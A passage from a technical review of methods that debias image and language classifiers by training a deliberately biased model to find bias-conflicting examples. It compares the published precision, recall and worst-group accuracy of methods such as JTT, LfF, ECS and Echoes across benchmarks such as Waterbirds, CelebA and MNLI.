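| Ordinary, fully trained | 27.0% / 13.3% | 0.8% / 1.5% | 49.2% / 78.9% |
| Stopped early, as in JTT | 45.6% / 47.9% | 2.2% / 20.6% | 58.9% / 86.2% |
| GCE loss, as in LfF | 37.0% / 27.8% | 23.4% / 16.9% | 76.6% / 84.2% |
| GCE loss, scores averaged over epochs | 89.3% / 52.1% | 45.7% / 27.3% | 86.3% / 86.2% |
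| ECS, their own method | 98.8% / 67.6% | 84.8% / 50.0% | 89.5% / 89.1% |
| No debiasing | – | – | 73.6% / 77.4% |

Zhao and colleagues measured recall at cut-offs chosen to give the models similar precision, 91–100% on the digits and 78–80% on the faces. At these cut-offs, the early-stopped model missed 98% of the bias-conflicting digits and 79% of the bias-conflicting faces.

JTT has no such cut-off. It picks every example that the early model misclassifies, which should raise recall and lower precision. *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection* (Pastore, Ciranni and colleagues, 2024) lists an F1 of 0.42 for JTT on Waterbirds. This means that precision and recall were both at least 0.27, and at least one of them was no higher than 0.42. So JTT picked mostly bias-aligned examples, missed most of the bias-conflicting ones, or both. It still did well on the worst Waterbirds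 group, so upweighting evidently tolerates a good deal of error in which examples are picked.

But very low recall can hurt the main model. On the digits, the main model was less accurate when trained with the picks of the ordinary or early-stopped model than with no debiasing. About 1,200 of the 60,000 training images are bias-conflicting, and the ordinary model found roughly ten of them. Gradient alignment, the training method in this comparison, gives the picked group about as much total influence as all the other examples together. A handful of images therefore supplied around half of the training signal, while nearly 1,200 bias-conflicting images stayed in the wrong group.

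Having few bias-conflicting examples is less of a problem if the method finds all of them. With true labels, gradient alignment reached 53.9% on a training set with only 30 bias-conflicting digits, compared with 14.1% for ordinary training.

### What a more accurate proxy gains

Keeping the debiasing step the same and changing only the picks makes it easier to judge how much their accuracy matters. *Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation* (Morerio, Ragonesi and Murino, 2024) does this on Corrupted CIFAR-10. The method blends a picked image with an unpicked one, x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, blends their labels in the same proportion, and learns how to choose λ. The paper compares four sources of picks: chance, a network's errors at one point in training, its errors over the whole training history, and the true labels.

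| Bias-aligned share | No debiasing | Random picks | One point in training | Whole history | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 45.2% | 50.3% | 60.9% | 64.6% | 66.3% |
| 98% | 30.2% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.2% | 59.4% |
| 99% | 22.7% | 29.7% | 49.3% | 50.6% | 54.7% |
| 99.5% | 17.9% | 21.5% | 42.5% | 43.7% | 49.0% |

Better picks gave higher accuracy in every row. However, even random picks beat ordinary training, by ten points in the second row. Morerio and colleagues attribute this gain to the regularising effect of blending images. A gain over ordinary training therefore does not by itself show that the proxy found the bias.

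Their published F1 scores are probably averages of two scores, one for the bias-aligned examples and one for the bias-conflicting examples. When 95% of the data is bias-aligned, they report 0.37 for random picks, 0.65 for picks based on one point in training and 0.74 for picks based on the whole history. Marking half of the data at random should give an F1 of 0.09 for the bias-conflicting examples and 0.66 for the bias-aligned ones, which average to the reported 0.37. If the other scores were calculated the same way, the F1 for bias-conflicting examples alone was nearer 0.5 than 0.74, even with the whole history.

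Pastore and colleagues made a similar comparison with their own method, MoDAD, which picks examples with an anomaly detector. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, replacing those picks with true labels raised accuracy from 50.5% to 53.8% when 95% of the data was bias-aligned, and from 27.3% to 36.0% when 99.5% was. They also replaced MoDAD's picks with JTT's error set. On Waterbirds, this lowered accuracy on bias-conflicting test images from 89.4% to 87.9%, a drop no larger than the variation between runs. On BFFHQ, a set of face images in which age is the target and gender is the bias attribute, it lowered that accuracy from 68.3% to 61.1%, one point above ordinary training. Only 0.5% of BFFHQ training images are bias-conflicting, compared with 5% for Waterbirds, so wrong picks can easily outnumber right ones.

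### When to stop the biased model

Morerio and colleagues also tracked the correlation between an ordinary network's errors and the true bias labels while the network trained on Corrupted CIFAR-10. The correlation was about 0.6 when training accuracy reached 75%. The results were similar when they used each example's loss instead of the errors.

This looks like good evidence for early stopping, but the reported accuracy of 75% and correlation of 0.6 don't quite fit together. At 75% accuracy, the network misclassifies a quarter of the data. If 5% of the data is bias-conflicting, the correlation between errors and bias-conflicting examples cannot exceed 0.40, even if the network misclassifies every one of those examples. A correlation of 0.6 would require at least 11% of the data to be bias-conflicting, which is more than in any version with reported results. The mismatch may have arisen because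 accuracy was recorded during an epoch, while the network was still learning, and errors were counted afterwards.

The same arithmetic limits precision. A network that stops at 85% training accuracy marks 15% of the data as bias-conflicting. If the true share is 5%, precision is at most one third, and if it is 0.5%, precision is at most about 3%. Further training shrinks the error set, but the network also begins to fit bias-conflicting examples. Stopping at a chosen accuracy at least fixes the size of the error set in advance, which stopping after a chosen number of epochs does not do. JTT's best number of epochs also varied widely between datasets.

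Averaging over epochs makes the choice less important. An example that the network gets wrong throughout training is more likely to be bias-conflicting than one it gets wrong at a single checkpoint. On coloured digits, averaging raised average precision from 37.0% to 89.3% for the GCE model and from 27.0% to 53.8% for an ordinary model. For the ordinary model, averaging also worked better than early stopping.

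Morerio and colleagues also use the history during training. Every five epochs, they lower the weight of examples that the network often got wrong. If the network classified an example correctly in only one of the five epochs, the example's weight falls from its initial value of 1 to 0.4, and a second such period reduces it to 0. This makes hard examples even harder to learn, and the method finally picks those that the network never classified correctly.

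Training of the main model may also have to stop early. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, LfF reached 84.4% on CelebA at its best epoch but only 61.0% at its last, ten points below ordinary training at the same stage. Researchers usually report results from the epoch that does best on the test set. Zhao and colleagues call this overly optimistic because a user without bias labels can't tell which epoch that is. Their own method lost only about two points between its best epoch and its last.

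### Biased models that learn the exceptions

GCE slows the biased model's fitting of bias-conflicting examples but doesn't prevent it, as it was meant to. Hu, Tu and Sang (2023), in *Echoes*, trained both ordinary and GCE models for 30 epochs and measured their errors in each group. Errors on bias-conflicting training examples kept falling, and on CelebA the ordinary model's were close to zero by the end. In the first epochs, when these examples still stood out, the models also misclassified a fair number of bias-aligned ones.

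In *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) measured how much this contamination harms LfF. They removed chosen shares of each group from the biased model's training data but left the main model's data unchanged. The biased model used ordinary cross entropy, and 1% of the original data was bias-conflicting. Dogs & Cats is a set of pet photographs in which the animal's colour is the bias attribute.

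| Bias-aligned examples kept | Bias-conflicting examples kept | Coloured digits | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 58.5% | 62.1% | 53.1% |
| 100% | 60% | 73.9% | 74.0% | 71.0% |
| 100% | 20% | 81.6% | 79.4% | 79.2% |
| 60% | 20% | 75.8% | 75.9% | 63.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 63.2% | 69.1% | 60.8% |

Removing four fifths of the bias-conflicting examples, less than 1% of the data, from the biased model's training set raised the main model's accuracy by 17 to 26 points. But the biased model also needs plenty of bias-aligned examples. Most of the gain disappeared when four fifths of those were removed too.

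A user without bias labels has to guess which examples to remove. Lee and colleagues' method, BiasEnsemble, first trains five GCE models from different random starting weights, each for 1,000 steps. It removes every example whose correct label gets a probability below 0.99 from at least three of the five models. It then trains the biased model on the remaining examples and runs LfF as before.

| | Coloured digits | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats |
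|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-conflicting examples removed, one model | 95.4% | 75.5% | 88.0% |
| Bias-conflicting examples removed, five models | 98.6% | 75.6% | 90.5% |
| Bias-aligned examples removed, one model | 15.9% | 15.5% | 14.1% |
| Bias-aligned examples removed, five models | 0.04% | 7.8% | 11.4% |
| LfF accuracy, no filter | 76.8% | 69.2% | 71.7% |
| LfF accuracy, one model as filter | 79.5% | 71.5% | 77.0% |
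| LfF accuracy, five models as filter | 81.2% | 75.1% | 81.5% |

On BFFHQ, the five models found hardly any more bias-conflicting examples than one model did, but they discarded half as many bias-aligned ones. They also made the results more stable. On Dogs & Cats, the standard deviation between runs fell from 6.6 points to 1.1. Averaging five biased models without removing any examples worked less well, because each model gradually learned the target.

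Zhao and colleagues' method, ECS, filters examples throughout training. It trains two biased models side by side and updates each only on examples whose correct label it already predicts confidently. If only one model is confident about an example, that model may have memorised it, so ECS reverses the gradient to make it forget. The final score averages both models over many epochs. Average precision on the digits was 95.0% with one model, 98.8% with two and 99.0% with four.

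Filtering by confidence is sensitive to the threshold, however. A threshold that is too low lets bias-conflicting examples through and reduces recall, while one that is too high prevents the models from learning the harder bias-aligned examples and reduces precision. Zhao and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 for the digits, 0.1 for Corrupted CIFAR-10 and 0.9 for the two-class datasets. Performance on the digits was stable over a wide range around 0.5, but a user with a new dataset would still have to guess a rough starting point.

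Echoes halves an example's weight in the biased model after every epoch in which that model misclassifies it, if the model has already learned the class reasonably well. The main model uses the inverse weight. An example misclassified in five such epochs counts for 1/32 in the biased model and 32 in the main one, before a correction that gives the classes equal total weight. This weighting kept the biased model's error high on bias-conflicting training examples, but the change was smaller on test data. The biased model's accuracy on bias-conflicting CelebA faces was 65.5%, compared with 68.5% for an ordinary model, so the biased model probably still learned part of the target.

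Testing on held-out examples deals with memorisation more directly, because a network cannot memorise examples it was not trained on. XRM, which Pezeshki and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains two networks on different random halves of the data and uses each one's errors on the half it did not see. It also encourages each network to copy the other's confident held-out mistakes, which strengthens the bias. Held-out errors still include mislabelled examples, because a network that has learned the class correctly will not predict the wrong label.

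In uLA, also from 2023, Tsirigotis and colleagues take the biased model's features from self-supervised training, which uses no class labels, so the features can't encode memorised labels for individual examples. In published results collected by Pastore and colleagues, uLA has 86.1% accuracy on bias-conflicting Waterbirds images, compared with 86.0% for JTT and 89.4% for MoDAD. uLA is about as accurate as JTT on these images, but it was designed to work without the labelled validation set that JTT needs.

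### Hard and mislabelled examples

Bias-aligned examples can be hard for many reasons, such as a blurred photograph or an unusual pose. When bias-conflicting examples are rare, even a small error rate on bias-aligned ones greatly lowers the precision of using errors to find bias-conflicting examples. Suppose that 1% of the data is bias-conflicting and the biased model misclassifies all of it, along with 5% of the rest. Then only 17% of the misclassified examples are bias-conflicting.

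Zhao and colleagues' results for ECS on Corrupted CIFAR-10 show this effect clearly:

| Bias-aligned share | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.3% | 92.4% |
| 98% | 92.3% | 94.2% |
| 99% | 87.6% | 93.2% |
| 99.5% | 76.0% | 94.8% |

Precision fell because there were fewer bias-conflicting examples to find, not because ECS got worse at recognising bias-aligned ones. In every row, it wrongly picked between 0.1% and 0.2% of the bias-aligned examples. Real photographs were harder, and on Waterbirds ECS had a precision of 77.7% and a recall of 65.2%.

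How much low precision matters depends on how a method uses the picks. BiasEnsemble's filter removed about ten bias-aligned BFFHQ images for every bias-conflicting one, a precision of roughly 9%, yet LfF still gained almost six points. The filter removed only 7.8% of the bias-aligned images, so the biased model still had enough useful examples to train on. If JTT used the same picks, it would upweight all the difficult bias-aligned images among them.

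Upweighting mislabelled examples is worse than upweighting difficult ones, because it trains the main model to predict wrong labels. This may be why LfF did so badly on Lin and colleagues' coloured digits. An ensemble of biased models does little to prevent this upweighting, since all of its members will assign low probability to the wrong labels.

MoDAD tries to separate hard examples from bias-conflicting ones by using a network's internal features as well as its errors. It trains the network with GCE, then fits an anomaly detector (a one-class support vector machine) for each class to the features of the correctly classified examples. The detector picks the most unusual examples in the class, half as many as the network misclassified. It could therefore pass over a blurred landbird on land if the bird's features still resembled those of other landbirds.

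On Waterbirds, MoDAD had an F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.42 for JTT and 0.36 for GEORGE, which clusters the features of an ordinary model. The JTT and GEORGE figures come from published results, so the set-ups may differ. MoDAD fits one detector per class, and using a single detector for all classes instead lowered accuracy on bias-conflicting BFFHQ images from 68.3% to 59.7%, slightly below ordinary training. But a feature vector can be unusual for reasons other than a missing bias attribute. For example, a rare species on its usual background might look just as anomalous.

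### Training data without a bias

Someone who doesn't know what a dataset's bias is may not know whether it has one. A half-trained network makes errors on any dataset, even an unbiased one, so JTT and LfF will always emphasise some examples. Zhao and colleagues tested this on digits whose colours were unrelated to their labels. Ordinary training reached 97.8% accuracy, LfF 95.1%, and their own method, ECS with gradient alignment, 96.8%. They report that their method tends to treat hard examples as bias-conflicting here.

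The 2.7-point drop in accuracy means that LfF made more than twice as many errors as ordinary training. The drop could be larger on a dataset with more ambiguous images or wrong labels, since handwritten digits have few of either.

Morerio and colleagues raised accuracy on standard CIFAR-10 from 92.9% to 94.0% with their method, and a simpler version without learned blending reached 93.7%. CIFAR-10 has no known bias to remove, so the gain probably came from blending images, which often improves classifiers. They did not report results for ordinary blending of randomly chosen images on this dataset, so it is unclear whether using the biased model to choose images contributed anything.

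The two experiments suggest that when the data are unbiased, the debiasing step matters more than which examples the biased model picks. Reweighting distorts a training set that was already balanced, while blending adds variety to it. Neither result helps a user find out whether a bias exists, because a list of hard examples looks much the same with or without one.

### Several biases at once

A proxy can be accurate for one bias and miss another. Zhao and colleagues report results on Multi-Color MNIST, in which the left and right halves of each digit's background are coloured separately. The left colour matches the digit in 99% of training images and the right colour in 95%. The figures for LfF and EIIL come from earlier work.

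| Method | Both colours match | Only left matches | Only right matches | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | 99.6% | 4.7% | 98.6% | 5.1% |
| EIIL | 100.0% | 97.2% | 70.8% | 10.9% |
| ECS with gradient alignment | 100.0% | 89.7% | 96.1% | 24.3% |

LfF was almost always right when the right colour matched and almost always wrong when it didn't. It seems to have removed the left-hand bias, but the resulting model depended on the right-hand one. This is probably because its biased model learned the stronger correlation, so the main model's training gave more weight to images whose left colour was misleading. If the two colours are independent given the digit, the right colour still matches in 95% of those images, so upweighting them does nothing to reduce the model's reliance on it. Both colours mislead in only about one in 2,000 images. Even the best method in the comparison classified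 fewer than a quarter of such test images correctly.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues named this pattern in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They also created UrbanCars, a dataset of composite images for classifying cars as urban or country. The background and an object beside the car are both bias attributes. Hu and colleagues trained on a version with 8,000 images in which each attribute matched the car 95% of the time. They measured reliance on each attribute by the gap in accuracy between test images where it matched and those where it did not.

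| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Background gap | Object gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.6% | 19.2% | 48.9 | 23.7 |
| BPA | 63.8% | 21.6% | 32.3 | 29.7 |
| JTT | 69.5% | 33.3% | 39.3 | 13.9 |
| LfF | 64.0% | 35.7% | 27.7 | 5.7 |
| Echoes | 63.2% | 48.5% | 4.8 | 15.7 |

BPA, which reweights clusters of a biased model's features, reduced reliance on the background but increased reliance on the object. JTT and LfF reduced both, so reducing one bias does not always worsen the other. Echoes nearly eliminated the background gap but left a larger object gap than LfF did.

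The comparison probably favours Echoes somewhat, because Hu and colleagues evaluated every method at its last epoch, when methods that depend on early stopping do badly. Group DRO, which had access to bias labels, reached only 20.8% on the worst group, barely better than ordinary training.

On CelebA, with gender and age as the two biases, Echoes raised worst-group accuracy for recognising smiles from 36.0% to 58.7%, but average accuracy over all groups fell from 76.0% to 69.5%. For recognising arched eyebrows, ordinary training had a gender gap of 63.5 points and an age gap of 19.9. LfF and JTT reduced the gender gap to 56.9 and 59.5 but increased the age gap to 22.5 and 21.8. Echoes reduced the gender gap to 7.5 but also increased the age gap, to 21.7. Methods that learn the bias from a single model seem to concentrate on the stronger shortcut, and sometimes slightly widen the gap for the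 weaker one.

Counting biases is harder than these benchmarks suggest, because one annotated attribute can correspond to several visual shortcuts. Lee and colleagues used heat maps to see which parts of a face influenced biased models that differed only in their random starting weights. One model relied mainly on the lips and another on the hairstyle, although the annotated bias was gender for both. This was one reason BiasEnsemble uses several models.

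It also complicates the measurement of precision and recall. A woman with short hair may be bias-aligned according to her gender label but bias-conflicting for a network that associates women with long hair. If the biased model picks her, the benchmark counts this as a mistake, even though the biased model has correctly found an example on which that network's shortcut fails. CHORD, a 2026 detection method, is based on the same concern that annotated attributes may differ from the shortcuts a model uses, and on the view that any single representation gives incomplete evidence of bias.

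## Whether the gains carry over to other tasks and datasets

A debiasing method that works on a few benchmarks may not work for a new dataset, bias or task, and success on one of these is only weak evidence of success on the others.

### Four claims about generalisation

| Claim | What a test would need |
|---|---|
| The method works on a new dataset | A dataset nobody used to develop the method, with a similar task and bias, and a rule for choosing settings fixed in advance |
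| The method works on a new kind of bias | The same task with a different bias, and a separate measure of reliance on each bias |
| The method works on a new task | The same inputs and bias, but a different label to predict |
| A proxy learned on one task helps on another | A proxy learned on the first task and then frozen, with no information about the bias in the second |

Few experiments change only the data, the bias or the task. Moving from Waterbirds to MNLI changes all three, so a failure on MNLI could have several causes. Nam and colleagues' experiments on CelebA come closer to testing the effect of the task alone. Gender was the bias attribute in both tasks, but LfF gained far more on hair colour than on heavy makeup.

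Most methods also train a new biased model for every dataset. Patil and colleagues' small gains on three datasets, for example, came from learning a separate confounder for each one. Such results can show that a training method works across datasets, but not that a biased model trained on one dataset would help on another.

### Seven methods under one protocol

Published results are hard to compare because researchers use different networks, different versions of the same dataset and different rules for choosing settings. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, reran seven methods with the same network and search procedure on each dataset. They chose settings by average accuracy over the groups of a validation set, which requires bias labels for that set.

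One of their three datasets, Biased MNIST, is new. Each image is a grid of nine cells with a digit in one of them. Seven other properties are correlated with the digit, including its colour, its position, the background colour and the shapes in the other cells. Each property has the value assigned to that digit in 70% of training images and in 10% of test images, the rate expected by chance. If the properties are otherwise independent, only about one training image in 4,600 has none of the seven values assigned to its digit.

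| Method | CelebA | Biased MNIST | GQA-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.3% | 42.0% | 44.8% |
| LfF | 77.8% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| RUBi, given true bias labels | 87.2% | 38.9% | 24.1% |
| Group DRO, given true bias labels | 88.5% | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 88.6% | 41.3% | 46.9% |

LfF is the only method here that trains a biased model without bias labels. It gained almost 15 points on Biased MNIST and a negligible amount on GQA-OOD, but lost 2.5 points on CelebA. The CelebA and GQA-OOD figures come from single runs, so small differences may be noise. Spectral decoupling, which has no biased model and only penalises large outputs, had the highest accuracy on two of the three datasets.

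Shrestha and colleagues tested RUBi on a new kind of bias by replacing its question-only branch with one that received a true bias variable, so it had a perfect proxy for that variable. On Biased MNIST, they gave it one of the seven variables at a time and averaged the results. RUBi came to rely less on the labelled variable but still relied heavily on the other six, much as in the Whac-A-Mole experiments. LfF did better, perhaps because its biased model can learn any of the seven. On Multi-Color MNIST, however, LfF seemed to remove only the stronger of two biases.

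The harm a bias does also depends on the network. The networks Shrestha and colleagues tested made little use of the digit's position. Their accuracy differed by 2.2 to 8.7 points between images where position matched the digit and images where it did not. When the researchers added layers that encode coordinates, the gaps grew to between 11.1 and 25.6 points. A small or restricted biased model could therefore miss a bias that the main model can use.

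True group labels can also hurt if they define the wrong groups. On GQA-OOD, group DRO scored 46.9% when the groups were rare and common answers, but 10.8% when they were 115 types of answer. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) likewise finds that some choices of subgroup give worse results than no mitigation. Methods that infer groups from a biased model run the same risk, and their users can't check the groups against a known attribute.

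Shrestha and colleagues could not reproduce the published LfF result on CelebA. With the default q = 0.7 in the GCE loss, LfF reached 86% accuracy on blond men, the rarest group, but had low accuracy on the other groups. It did best with q = 0.1, where an example to which the biased model gives a probability of 0.1 keeps 79% of its usual gradient, compared with 20% at q = 0.7. LfF therefore worked best on CelebA when its biased model hardly amplified the bias. LfF's gain also depends on the baseline, since ordinary training reached 80.3% in Shrestha and colleagues' experiments but only 70.25% in Nam and colleagues'.

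### Twelve datasets without group labels

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 methods on 12 datasets and trained over 10,000 models. For each method they tried 16 random combinations of settings, then reran the best one with three random seeds. The table shows worst-group accuracy when neither the training nor the validation data has bias labels. The last column is for a simple method that samples every class equally often and uses no biased model.

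| Dataset | Ordinary training | JTT | LfF | Class-balanced sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 71.2% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 48.3% | 53.0% | 74.1% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 63.2% | 51.0% | 42.2% | 61.0% |
| MNLI | 66.4% | 65.1% | 57.3% | 66.8% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 82.1% | 82.6% | 72.3% | 81.0% |
| ImageNetBG (objects, new backgrounds) | 76.8% | 77.0% | 70.1% | 77.7% |
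| NICO++ (objects in six contexts) | 35.0% | 30.6% | 28.8% | 30.6% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 68.6% | 64.9% | 62.2% | 67.5% |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 80.4% | 83.8% | 84.0% | 82.6% |
| CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) | 50.1% | 57.9% | 50.1% | 55.0% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 41.7% | 60.4% | 13.7% | 74.3% |
| Living17 (animals) | 27.7% | 28.3% | 26.4% | 31.4% |
| Average | 59.9% | 60.1% | 52.9% | 64.3% |

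JTT does about as well as ordinary training on average, but it would be about 1.5 points behind if CheXpert were excluded. LfF beat ordinary training on only two datasets. Class-balanced sampling was more accurate than JTT on CheXpert and far more accurate on CelebA, so part of JTT's gain on such datasets may come from giving the rarer class more weight.

Yang and colleagues explain the uneven results by the type of shift between training and test data. The types include spurious correlations, class imbalance (some classes are rare in training), attribute imbalance (some attribute values are rare in training), and the hardest, unseen attributes (some attribute values in the test data never occur in training). The methods they tested consistently improved on ordinary training for spurious correlations and class imbalance, but hardly helped with attribute imbalance and often did worse than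 ordinary training on unseen attributes. JTT and LfF could not be expected to help much with unseen attributes, because a biased model can't pick out examples that aren't in the training set.

A method can also raise worst-group accuracy while getting worse in other respects. On some datasets, Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and precision on the worst class. A method that predicts a rare class more often will find more of its members but also raise more false alarms, which matters if the class is a disease. Shrestha and colleagues saw a similar pattern on CelebA, where methods that did better on blond faces did worse on the others.

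### Tuning without group labels

JTT's results depend on when the first model stops training and on the upweighting factor λ. Without group labels, choosing these settings by ordinary validation accuracy tends to give the wrong ones. Suppose 95% of the validation set is bias-aligned, and a small λ gives 99% accuracy on those examples and 50% on the rest, while a large λ gives 94% and 85%. Overall accuracy is then 96.6% with the small λ and 93.6% with the large one, so a user who goes by overall accuracy will choose the small λ and keep most of the bias.

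Yang and colleagues propose selecting models by their accuracy on the worst class, which requires only ordinary class labels. They tested several rules for deciding when to stop training and compared each with an oracle that uses group labels. Averaged over six datasets, worst-group accuracy was 1.8 points below the oracle's when training stopped at the best worst-class accuracy, and 15.0 points below when it stopped at the best overall accuracy. On CheXpert, the latter gap was 30.9 points.

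This is encouraging, but four of the six datasets have imbalanced classes, which makes the worst class a helpful guide to the worst group. In the example above, the rule fails if both classes are equally common and equally biased, because worst-class accuracy is then the same as overall accuracy. MetaShift is the only one of the six with a spurious correlation but no class imbalance. On MetaShift, the two rules performed almost equally, with losses of 1.5 and 1.9 points.

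JTT did much worse in this comparison than in Liu and colleagues' experiments, which used validation group labels to choose its settings. Its worst-group accuracy was 71.2% instead of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 48.3% instead of 81.1% on CelebA. Missing labels may not be the main reason, since accuracy fell by less than two points on average over all methods when Yang and colleagues removed validation labels but kept everything else the same. They also searched for settings differently from Liu and colleagues, and their 16 random trials may have missed the unusual settings that JTT needs.

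Shrestha and colleagues tested sensitivity to the validation data more directly. They trained nine models per method, with different learning rates and weight penalties, and selected among them using a weighted accuracy,

Acc(α) = Σ_g p_g^α · Acc_g / Σ_g p_g^α,

where p_g is group g's share of the data and Acc_g is the accuracy on that group. With α = 1, this is ordinary accuracy on data like the training set, and with α = 0 every group counts equally. Negative values favour the rare groups. As they varied α from −1 to 2 on CelebA, the selected LfF models differed widely in accuracy on both the rare group and the others.

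Good hyperparameter settings may not carry over either. Low learning rates and strong weight penalties help reweighting and group DRO on some benchmarks, but on Biased MNIST every method did best with the highest learning rate and the weakest weight penalty tested.

### Why benchmarks favour different methods

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, examined published results from Yang and colleagues' benchmark and found that a method's success on one dataset often doesn't predict its success on another. DFR, which retrains only a network's final classifier, was the best method on Waterbirds but second to last on NICO++.

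Some of this disagreement may be noise. In the results without any group labels, DFR had the highest accuracy of all on NICO++, at 38.0%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. But Bell and colleagues argue that some benchmarks are also poor tests of debiasing. They propose three criteria:

- Ordinary training must fail, meaning that its accuracy must differ between groups.
- The benchmark must discriminate, meaning that different methods must get different worst-group accuracies.
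- It must have convergent validity, meaning that it ranks methods much as similar benchmarks do and differently from dissimilar ones.

The third criterion needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues use the statistic K, which compares an ordinary model with one that gives small groups more weight in training:

K = log [ P(labels of the worst group | reweighted model) / P(labels of the worst group | ordinary model) ].

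For a single test image, if the reweighted model gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 and the ordinary model gives it 0.3, the ratio is 2 and its natural logarithm is 0.69. A high K means the spurious correlation accounts for much of the difficulty of the task. Unlike the correlation between label and attribute, K also reflects how easily the network learns each feature. Bell and colleagues checked this on Waterbirds by adding noise to the backgrounds, which lowered K, and to the birds, which raised it.

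The spreads in the table are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column measures how quickly agreement with other benchmarks declines as the difference in K grows, so higher is better.

| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
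| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

ImageNetBG fails all three criteria, while MNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only convergent validity. Bell and colleagues built Animals vs. Plants as a check, using a geographic attribute that networks can hardly detect, so its failure is reassuring. They stress that they are criticizing how researchers have used MNLI, since it was not designed to test debiasing.

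On this account, different methods do best on Waterbirds and NICO++ because the two datasets measure different things. NICO++ has a K of −0.47, so something other than a spurious correlation must make its worst group hard. There is therefore no reason to expect a method that removes shortcuts to help there.

Bell and colleagues give no fixed cut-offs for the criteria, and MetaShift passes with a spread between methods not much larger than ImageNetBG's. The verdict on MNLI is doubtful because they calculated K with BERT for text and with a ResNet for images, and they concede elsewhere that the two kinds of K aren't comparable. MNLI can therefore be properly compared only with CivilComments.

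Their advice is to calculate K for a new dataset and use the best method from the valid benchmark with the closest K. This gave the highest accuracy, or tied for it, on five of eight test datasets. On MetaShift, however, it was almost eight points less accurate than resampling, the best method on average over the valid benchmarks. Averaged over all eight datasets, always using resampling was about half a point more accurate than following the advice. Calculating K also requires group labels, so the advice is of little use to someone who chose a biased model because they had no group labels.

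The best method can differ even between closely matched benchmarks. Citybirds is Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and it has the same K. LISA was best on Waterbirds and reweighting was best on Citybirds, although the two scored within about two points of each other. Neither JTT nor LfF was best on any of the eleven benchmarks, but some of the best methods can use group labels in training, which gives them an unfair advantage over methods that work without them.

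### Bias that remains in the features

A debiased model that does better on a new test set may still encode the bias in its internal features. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested for this by training a probe, a simple linear classifier, on a model's features. In one task, the probe predicted whether all of a hypothesis's words appear in the premise, which was true of half its examples.

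They measured how easily the probe found the bias by compression, which compares the number of bits needed to transmit the probe's labels without and with the model's features. A yes-or-no label costs one bit without them. With a compression of 3.2 it costs 0.31 bits, and with 4.8 it costs 0.21. These are some of the results for word overlap on MNLI:

| Model | Compression | Probe accuracy | Accuracy on HANS non-entailments (overlap type) |
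|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before fine-tuning | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| PoE with TinyBERT | 3.6 | 90.9% | 63.5% |
| Confidence regularisation, shallow model | 4.6 | 92.3% | 53.2% |
| Debiased focal loss with TinyBERT | 4.8 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

Confidence regularisation trains the main model to copy another model's predictions, after softening those predictions on examples where the biased model is confident. Debiased focal loss multiplies each example's loss by (1 − p_B)^γ, where p_B is the biased model's probability for the correct label. All the debiasing methods tested on MNLI improved accuracy on these HANS pairs and made overlap easier to extract from the model's features.

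Mendelson and Belinkov also report that methods with larger gains on the test sets tended to leave the bias easier to extract. The correlation was positive in six of seven combinations of bias and dataset, reaching as high as 0.76, and was −0.26 for negation words on MNLI. Each correlation comes from only six to eight models, and none is statistically significant on its own at the 5% level. Their experiment with a single method is a better test. As they strengthened the debiasing by raising γ from 1 to 4, overlap became steadily easier to extract.

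Two of the methods were exceptions on SNLI, an older dataset for the same task. They made overlap harder to extract than ordinary fine-tuning did and still improved accuracy on HANS. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) repeats the probing on MNLI, SNLI and FEVER. It again finds that existing methods make biases easier to extract, but its own method, DCT, makes them harder.

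A probe can detect a bias in a model's features even if the model doesn't use it to make predictions. Mendelson and Belinkov acknowledge that the extra information may be useful, which fits Joshi and colleagues' argument about necessary features. The probing results therefore don't refute the gains on HANS, but they show that better predictions are poor evidence that the features are free of bias. This matters if someone reuses those features for another task.

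### Switching to a hidden bias

In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) point out that a probe can detect information that a model doesn't use, so they studied predictions instead. They built six datasets, each with a legitimate feature and two independent biases. The debiasing methods targeted one bias and had no information about the other. The researchers calculated the biased model's probabilities directly from the targeted bias so that the proxy's accuracy would not be in doubt.

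Reliance on a bias was measured by how often predictions agreed with it, where 0.5 means no influence. PoE reduced agreement with the targeted bias from 0.85–0.99 to about 0.5 on every dataset. The table shows how PoE affected reliance on the hidden bias and accuracy on examples with neither bias.

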